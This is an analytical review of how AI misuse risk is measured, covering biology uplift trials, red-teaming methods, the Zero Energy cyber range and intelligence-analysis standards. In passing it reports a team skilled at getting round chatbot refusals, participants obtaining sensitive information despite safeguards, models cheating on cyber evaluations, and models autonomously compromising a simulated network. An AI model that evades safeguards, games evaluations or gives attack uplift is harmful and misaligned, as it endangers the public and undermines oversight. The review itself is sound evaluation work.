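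Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, and then used a wrong combination. The researchers recoded everyone in the AI group by what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination, and four more had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may be as high as 12 of 29, or 41 percent.

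In the new count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed were working from a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed with a sound one. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the AI group submitted its first requests faster than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hands-on skill therefore explains the cloning result much less well than it first appeared to.

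It remains part of the explanation, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41 percent success rate is also imprecise: with only 29 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 59 percent. And people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, in which case the other 31 would have done worse at the bench even with a perfect plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether those 31 would have failed anyway.

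The recoded figures for the AI group also cannot explain why AI gave no advantage. The internet group had to solve the same puzzle without a chatbot's mistakes, and 18 percent of its members succeeded at cloning, compared with 16 percent of the AI group. Removing the bad advice would only have made the two groups equal. To give an advantage, AI would have to offer good advice that novices recognise and follow.

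Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. A rough calculation suggests how much this could raise the success rate. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32 percent instead of 16. This estimate is generous and covers only one of the three tasks. It does show that the failure of mid-2025 models is a poor basis for predicting how their successors would perform, but only a new trial in which people do the lab work can measure the actual effect.

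SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also directly dispute the tacit-knowledge argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is weak protection. This is expert judgment, from the same organisation as part of the reanalysis team, but the internet group in the Active Site trial offers some independent support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55 percent of novices learned it from the internet alone. Five of the group's 76 members completed all three core tasks without AI. A trial that finds no uplift can therefore still show that novices can do more without AI than people had assumed.

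### Larger gains at the desk

On written and computer-based tasks, models of the same generation helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four benchmarks had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI outscored those experts on three of them.

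*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the multiple of 4.16 in context by giving the novices' accuracy as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, but the assisted novices were still wrong most of the time. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, and rounding cannot account for the difference from 4.16, so the published multiple probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as question difficulty. The post also notes that the results were noisiest on the task it considers most relevant to misuse.

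The comparison with experts was not quite even either, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having ample time. Ten of the 57 participants, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, did all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding or problem-solving task each. Some participants had experience of testing language models, which the average novice lacks. On one long virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, which probably reduced the measured gain from AI.

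Even with these reservations, AI does seem to help more with desk tasks than with laboratory work. The interval for uplift on a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the interval for the desk tasks begins at 2.63. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But part of the difference comes from the starting success rates. In cell culture, 55 percent of people succeeded without AI, so AI could raise the rate at most 1.8-fold, whereas an accuracy that starts at 5 percent can rise up to 20-fold.

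The rest has more than one plausible cause. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know enough to ask such questions or spot a wrong answer. Novices also leave much of a model's ability unused. In the desk study, models alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. However, heavier AI users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This result is hard to interpret because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

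Text is also a poor way to teach some skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's confidence in AI fell, while members of the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Real experiments also produce ambiguous data, which tests built on images selected for scientific papers may miss. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, therefore introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Some of these obstacles will shrink as models and users improve, but a better text model does not by itself give users hands-on practice.

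### Trained people and developers' own trials

Trained people can judge a model's advice, so they may gain more from it than novices do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial in which doctoral-level biologists drew up plans for a dangerous biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. In a 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4.5, experts with AI scored 1.97 times as high as experts without it on a virus reconstruction task.

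The experts' ratio, 0.64 to 0.37, is about 1.7, compared with 4.16 for the novices. But the experts started from a much higher level and gained 27 points on their scale, while the novices gained 12 on theirs. The scales measure different things, so these figures do not establish that experts gain more. A modest multiple could be enough for an expert to produce a working plan, even though a much larger one leaves a novice far short. The experts in OpenAI's early study also gained more than the students, though chance could explain the difference.

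All this expert evidence concerns plans. A scoring guide gives credit for each sound element, but one mistake can ruin an experiment, so a plan that scores 0.64 may have no chance of working. Controlled trials have produced almost no public evidence of how much AI helps trained people in the laboratory. METR's post gives three reasons: teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, success at novel research is harder to define than success with an established method, and the work requires more careful oversight. This is probably the most serious gap in the literature for a threat assessment about a radicalised graduate student or a small group of specialists. The large laboratory trial deliberately excluded such people.

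Developers have acted on much less evidence than a trial of 153 people provides. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and that gains in Anthropic's own trials contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A small trial can justify caution when waiting is dangerous, but it gives only a rough estimate of effect size. Outsiders also have little to check when a developer designs, runs and reports the trial itself.

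The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either a pre-release version of the model Beam or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its best plan scored lower. If people can already use Kimi K3, this result is relevant to the marginal risk of releasing Beam, but it does not show how much either model adds to an internet search. If each developer compares its new model with the previous one on the market, the total contribution of AI could keep growing without any trial detecting a worrying increase.

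### Models, people and tasks that the trials miss

The laboratory trial's results apply to AI as it was in the summer of 2025. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and by the end of that year the leading developers had released several newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, since specialised biology tools and better interfaces may help people more.

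A METR post proposes large trials at least twice a year, with quick benchmark tests of each new model in between. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that the post gives for one well-known biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work. The proposal makes sense only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If anyone can download the model's weights, a worrying result six months later comes too late. Regular trials could build on the first one, which established how often novices succeed without AI, a rate that experts had previously disputed.

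These trials also tested particular kinds of novices. Everyone in the laboratory trial, for instance, had four hours of training in using language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a more exact way to select participants. The researchers set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for non-experts and checked more than 2,000 registrants by hand. They then compared a pre-release model against internet access, using 527 teams across the four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They also tried to balance earlier experience with language models across their groups. That precaution is worth copying because a trial's results depend on how well people use the model as well as on what it can do.

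Proxy tasks can bias the result in either direction. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so its participants never had to obtain materials or build anything. They did each task separately and didn't have to use the product of one in the next. The virus they made is generally easier to produce than influenza. These conditions make success more likely than it would be for an attacker. But an attacker might have a year instead of eight weeks, could ask other people for help, and could choose whichever route suited their abilities.

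Motivation is just as hard to reproduce. The volunteers in the laboratory trial earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. Someone who wanted to cause mass harm might persist much longer, or might be too erratic to finish anything, and no trial with ordinary volunteers can show which is more common. According to METR's analysis, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

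The laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, so it tested how much the models could help someone who had already got past them. In the desk study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards then in place. Because those participants had approved tasks and used particular models in 2025, the figure does not establish how a determined attacker would fare against the safeguards on a current model.

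Developers are also testing what models can do with less human involvement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms on its own. A simulation leaves out the physical handling of samples. But if automated equipment takes over more of that work, trials of whether beginners can do it by hand will measure an obstacle that some attackers no longer face. Testing this would require an experiment in which an AI system controls real equipment and a comparison group has the same equipment without AI.

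## What does red teaming establish?

Red teaming asks people to think like an opponent, whereas participants in uplift trials are usually volunteers doing a set task. But the term "red teaming" covers several activities that produce different evidence. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024), a think tank's advice to the US standards agency, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues note that AI practitioners use the term for "many distinct types of assurance techniques" and ask the agency to define them.

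A red team in an intelligence or military staff argues the opposing case. Its members assume the staff's main judgment is wrong, or plan as the enemy might, and look for the assumption most likely to fail. This practice, which includes devil's advocacy, can expose weak arguments and so improve the reasoning in an assessment, but it doesn't validate the assessment because it produces no new facts about what an AI system can do.

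AI developers usually use "red teaming" to mean having experts question a model to see whether it will give dangerous help. Casagrande's White House briefing was based on this kind of questioning. The questioning produces answers that someone who knows the subject has to check.

Teams can also role-play attackers and plan a whole operation with limited time and resources. For catastrophic misuse, Ee and colleagues recommend "adversary simulation", a demanding version in which the imagined attackers are persistent, motivated and well resourced. Unlike probing, planning an operation tests whether people can combine separate pieces of help. Nobody carries out the plan, so experts have to judge whether it would work. In cyber testing, a model can instead attack a simulated network, and testers can observe whether it succeeds.

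### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Suppose testers think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can give some kind of dangerous help. If it can, a thorough team would find out 90 percent of the time and a hurried team 20 percent. If it can't, either team has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, perhaps because a judge accepts a wrong answer. Given a team's result, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the ability.

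| Team | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 95% | 10% |
| Hurried | 80% | 46% |

The hurried team's failure barely moves the estimate from its starting point of 50 percent. If a report includes only the statement "our experts did not obtain dangerous help," readers cannot tell which row applies. They also need to know how skilled the testers were, how long they had, what access they had, and how hard they worked to draw out the model's abilities.

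These conditions vary a lot. Ee and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 went through six months of evaluation before release, and they warn that the ordinary commercial interface may not give outside testers enough access. They want outsiders to be able to fine-tune a model (train it further). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising limits on computing time even changed how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

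Testers are especially likely to miss attacks that rarely succeed. A 2 percent success rate is enough for a persistent attacker, but testers need about 150 failures in a row before they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 2 percent.

Recorded successes also need checking, because they may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success holds only for the conditions of the test, including who was asking and whether the safeguards were on.

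Zhang recounts that David Krueger told Canadian legislators that tests cannot show an AI system is safe, and that they should not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. In the same month, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next level of dangerous capability "may soon be difficult or impossible". Krueger is right that no number of failed attempts to find dangerous behavior proves a system safe. But in the example above, a thorough attempt that fails cuts the estimate from 50 percent to 10 percent, which is worth paying for. Whether 10 percent is low enough depends on the harm.

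### RAND's teams of planners

The best-known role-playing exercise on AI and biological weapons is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023. It divided 12 teams of three researchers among four scenarios, playing a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had the first chatbot, and one also had the second. The study suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. The study assigned chatbot access at random, so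 it was also a small uplift trial.

Four biology experts scored the plans' biological feasibility and four security experts scored their operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their scores after a structured discussion. The expert with the lowest score explained it first, then the expert with the highest. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which penalises plans that are much weaker on one side. Scores of 1 and 9 give a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

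Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.64). None of the plans was sound enough for an attacker to use.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that the same difference could have been significant with many more participants. That is true, but the teams with chatbots scored worse on average, so it is more useful to ask how large a benefit the study could have missed. The published scores for the 12 teams give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore decent evidence that those chatbots gave no large average benefit, but poor evidence against a small one. The comparison group had only four teams, so one team's behaviour could also shift the result. One of the four spent the first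 page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and without that team the group's average would have been 3.70.

Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. One chatbot refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it fell back on ordinary searching, so the null result for that chatbot doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or refused to share it. The other chatbot answered more freely, but the teams using it lost time checking its answers.

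Mouton and colleagues noticed the problem during the exercise and added a team skilled at getting round refusals, one of three extra teams that took part. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 plans. But only four experts scored it, and they did so without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A deduction of half a point would put it below the best plan from the original teams, which scored 5.11. Judging by the chat logs, the team seems to have owed its score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers and very little to the chatbot.

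Walsh also thought that the published conclusion, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, might be overstated, since the teams only wrote plans. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the participants or the study design might have produced a null result regardless of what the chatbots could do. They also suggested that such attacks may simply be very hard, citing a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. That is about 0.02 percent, although their report gives 0.0001. Such attacks may be rare because they are hard, or because few terrorists want to use biological weapons.

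The finding is now weak evidence about current AI. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far their chatbots fell short of being useful. By late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were outperforming doctoral-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Testing had also expanded from plans to laboratory work. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) describe a Los Alamos National Laboratory project, begun that July, to test whether GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the nearest recent counterpart to RAND's comparison, had the opposite result. Biologists with AI wrote significantly better plans than those without it.

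### A simulated network from start to finish

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a much clearer result from a cyber range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path in a company network where nobody deliberately planted one. In this respect it was harder than the range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that earlier network as small and weakly defended.

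Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems without human help.

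OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

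A test of the whole chain removes the need to guess how the steps depend on one another. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 74 to 100 percent. If the attack had seven phases, like the ransomware model in Anterola and colleagues' comparison, even a 74 percent chance of overall success would require an average chance of about 96 percent at each phase. Few experts estimating phase by phase would give figures that high. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and a test of isolated steps might not have required it.

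But the test left out part of the attack chain. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The result therefore depends on access that an attacker would normally have to gain. If the models could have gained that access only half the time, their overall success rate would have been about half as high.

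### How far the result carries over to real attacks

All 12 runs attacked the same network with the same fault, so they show how reliably the model can attack that network, but not what share of real companies it could break into. The test conditions also differed from those of a real attack in several ways, not all of which made the task easier.

| Condition in the range | Probable effect compared with a real attack |
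|---|---|
| No person or AI system responding to intrusions | Easier, since real defenders may notice and act during a 15-hour attack |
| Extra starting access from the router error | Easier |
| Some Windows protections off, and no software updates from September 2026 or later | Easier than a fully updated network |
| Models' cyber safeguards off | Easier than for a member of the public using the same model |
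| Design reviewed by security experts, with no planted weakness | Harder than many ordinary company networks |
| No human guiding the model | Harder than for a skilled attacker working with it |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear, since there is less to search but also less to exploit |

The biggest gap is probably the lack of human defenders. Automated protection was running on the machines, but nobody was there to investigate an alert, cut off a compromised computer or change a password. A model that sets off a lot of alerts could succeed in the range and fail against a company with a competent security team. Only a test with active defenders could measure how much difference they make.

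Because the safeguards were switched off, the test mainly shows what attackers could do if they got past them or used a downloadable model of equal ability. AISI found in 2026 that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, the range result would soon apply to models that anyone can run without safeguards. But AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will match closed models' more recent jumps in performance.

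AISI also considers its result to support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber risk rating for both models. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The support is strongest for the second condition, if a network without active defenders counts as a hardened target.

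Tests on real products are more informative for the first condition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". On a separate set of attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. These results confirm a large improvement between the two models, but they give reason not to treat the perfect score on one range as typical.

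Evidence from actual attacks is less dramatic. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also noted that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the NCSC saw the gains mainly in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

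So far, the known attackers are not doing what the models did in Zero Energy. That may be because they use weaker models, because easy targets make original research unnecessary, or because the most skilled attackers stay hidden. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) holds that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculus for all organisations. This is a reasonable response to evidence of capability, since better security is useful even if the feared attacks take a long time to come. Estimating how many companies will suffer such an attack would require evidence about attackers and defenders that the range was not built to provide.

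### Method, reporting and recruitment

Critics often object that red teaming has no standard method, so different teams' results are hard to compare. Mouton and colleagues accept the need for repeatable procedures but argue that too much standardisation produces "brittle solutions". Real attackers are inventive, and a fixed script would prepare defenders only for the threats its writers had imagined. Ee and colleagues take a similar view of evaluations in general. They want official guidance to specify the outcomes to test for and leave the methods open, because rigid methods soon become obsolete. That seems the better compromise, as long as testers publish what they did. Mouton and colleagues reported their teams' hours and make-up but did not name the chatbots, so others cannot repeat the test on the same models or examine how those models differed.

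Selective reporting is harder to deal with. A developer may publish only the tests its model passed, and a campaigner may publish the one alarming answer among hundreds of harmless ones. Mouton and colleagues tried to avoid such anecdotes by scoring every plan and comparing the chatbots' worrying answers with what was already online. Walsh worries about conflicts of interest when companies pay for studies of their own models, but notes that independent funding does not give researchers access to unreleased models. Ee and colleagues want outside testers to have adequate authority over scope and methods, and call for standards on who decides which results to report. They concede that testers who rely on a company for computing power are less independent.

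Recent practice is better in some respects. For Zero Energy, AISI disclosed its own setup error, the older model's failures, the disabled protections and the cost of the runs, and devoted much of the technical report to caveats. Irregular reported the category in which the system it tested solved nothing. AISI has also published a protocol for experiments on drawing out a model's abilities, and a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a test. These disclosures let readers judge a single result, but they don't reveal tests that an organisation chose not to publish.

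Walsh also points out that reducing a plan to a number leaves out the judges' reasons. Two plans may both score 3, one because the biology is wrong and the other because the police would notice. The reasons matter more to a defender than the score, since they show which obstacles are worth protecting. They are also the part of a red-team exercise that stays most useful when new models are released, because someone can check whether a newer model removes each obstacle.

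Red-teaming results also depend heavily on who takes part. Besides the team skilled with language models, RAND added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest of the 15, even though both had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably affected its score much more than access to AI did. They suggest using more teams and matching their skills more closely. Matching makes comparisons cleaner, but the teams should also have the skills of the attacker in the threat model, or the exercise will measure a different threat.

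Zero Energy used no human attackers, so differences between runs came from the model. For the same reason, Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much these models could help a human attacker. A human might supply judgment the model lacks, or might fail to make good use of its abilities.

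## What do intelligence analysts' standards require, and do they work?

Red teams can find out what a model can do, but not who will try to misuse it or how hard they will try. Intelligence analysts have worked on questions like these for decades, with evidence that is incomplete, often impossible to test and sometimes planted by an adversary. Governments act on their judgments anyway, as they now act on judgments about AI misuse. Analysts have made famous mistakes, which led to public inquiries and then written standards. More recently, psychologists have tested one of the profession's best-known techniques in controlled experiments.

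### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, known as a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and probably held chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no mobile factories, no substantial chemical stocks and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the failure, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments.

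According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, nearly all the information about mobile factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The Defense Department officers responsible for Curveball's reports failed to vet him, and CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts emerged after the estimate came out, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to strip questionable claims from a speech to the UN Security Council. The commission also found that repeated reports on one topic in the President's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from the same source.

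The estimate rested on an assumption that Iraq still had hidden weapons. This was reasonable at first, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for its old stocks. But over time the assumption "hardened into a presumption", in the commission's words, and analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The clearest example is how they treated some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because the tubes could be used that way and because Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. Yet the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Nobody could validate a theory held this way, because its supporters would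 not have accepted any evidence against it.

Analysts also built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainties forward, an effect the Senate Intelligence Committee described as "layering" (conclusions reprinted on the website OnTheIssues). The classified estimate did contain warnings, such as "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes (quoted in The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*). But the White Paper that the CIA published the same month left out many of the qualifications, including the words "we judge", so the public read opinions as facts. A draft of the White Paper existed in July 2002, two months before Congress insisted on an estimate, so the paper did not begin as a summary of it (Prados, *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*).

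Restoring the caveats would not have been enough, because the Senate committee found that the estimate's own conclusions were overstated or unsupported, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). It is less clear how much blame politicians deserve. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used them. The Senate committee did examine this, and found in 2008 that several of the administration's claims went beyond the intelligence, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The committee's senior Republican and three colleagues dismissed that report as a waste of time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

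### The Soviet programme

Western governments made the opposite mistake about Soviet biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 and in 1972 signed a treaty banning such weapons with the Soviet Union and other countries. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme only months before signing. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many nominally civilian.

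Few people in the West were looking for a Soviet biological weapons programme. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, recalls that governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved knowledgeable staff to other work. In 1979 a senior British official still described the biological threat as "nebulous". By Davis's account, technical experts persuaded their own governments that the programme was real only between 1989 and 1991. The director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and co-author Raymond Zilinskas, who judged US intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

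Analysts were right about the source of the April 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, from March 1980, attributed it to an accident at a military laboratory. The committee considered other explanations, including a mishap with vaccines, and found that none fitted. It concluded with "high probability" that the site had an active weapons programme. It also recorded a dissent from the State Department, which accepted that weapons stocks were involved but not that the site was currently producing them. According to the National Security Archive, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to review the evidence, doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that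 Russian and American researchers concluded years later that the spores had escaped from a military facility.

The two cases suggest that the weight given to a lack of evidence should depend on how hard people looked, as it does when a red team finds nothing. In the 1970s Western governments had largely stopped looking, so the lack of reports should have reassured them very little. Analysts also had reason to discount the lack of reports from Iraq, because collection there was poor. But poor collection did not justify treating contradictory information as further proof of concealment, as some analysts did.

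Underestimating a threat can also encourage analysts to overestimate it later. In November 1990 US agencies thought Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that its programme was much further along than they had believed. The WMD Commission considers this "humbling discovery" a major influence on the assessments that followed. Accounts of the Soviet biological weapons programme also overstated the threat. Davis wrote that the Soviet Union had long-range missiles with biological warheads ready before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence that it had any. A general policy of leaning towards either alarm or reassurance would have been wrong in one of these cases.

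### What Directive 203 requires

Congress reformed the intelligence agencies in 2004, and three years later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued common standards for analysis. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine standards of "tradecraft", or working method. Some of these cover matters such as clear argument and useful charts, and one sets rules for expressing likelihood and confidence. Five of the requirements would have been especially useful in 2002, and they apply just as well to claims about AI.

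Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, the sources' expertise, motives and possible bias, and the chance that someone is using them to deceive. They must separate evidence from assumptions and from the judgments they draw from both. If a conclusion depends on a linchpin assumption, one that would overturn it if false, they must state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have severe effects. They should name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment. They must also explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to the change.

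The table applies these requirements to a typical sentence about AI misuse: "Frontier AI could enable small criminal groups to break into well-defended company networks." The evidence comes mainly from Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

| Requirement | Application to the sentence |
|---|---|
| Source quality | A government institute ran the test in late 2026 and disclosed its flaws. It used one network, with no people responding to intrusions and with extra starting access. |
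| Evidence, assumption and judgment | *Evidence:* one model took over the network in all 12 runs. *Linchpin assumptions:* criminals can get such a model without its safeguards, and it can work for hours before anyone stops it. *Judgment:* small groups could therefore break into well-defended networks. |
| Alternatives | Criminals may keep to simple methods because those still work. Defenders may gain as much from the same models. States may use the ability long before small groups do. |
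| Indicators | A downloadable model completes the same range. A model fails, or succeeds, against active defenders. Investigators find criminals using new flaws that AI discovered. |
| Change of view | An older model failed every run on this network, so earlier assessments had less reason for concern. |

An analyst who followed the directive might write this instead: "In a test without active defenders, an AI model took over a simulated company network every time. If criminals can obtain such a model without safeguards, and if it can avoid detection for about 15 hours, small groups could break into some well-defended networks. This judgment would be weaker if the model failed a test against active defenders." The new version is longer and less quotable, and it still needs a statement of how likely such break-ins are. But readers can see which facts to check and where they might object.

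The directive's weak point is that a reviewer can see immediately whether a document lists its assumptions, but may have to wait years to learn whether its conclusion was right. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports from across the agencies and has an ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Its account of these reviews includes no evidence that reports meeting the standards are more accurate. A team could also satisfy the rule on alternatives by listing a few weak ones and dismissing them. The standards make errors easier to find, which is valuable in itself, but experiments are needed to test whether they also reduce the number of errors.

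### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Most of the relevant experiments concern a single technique. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
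3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
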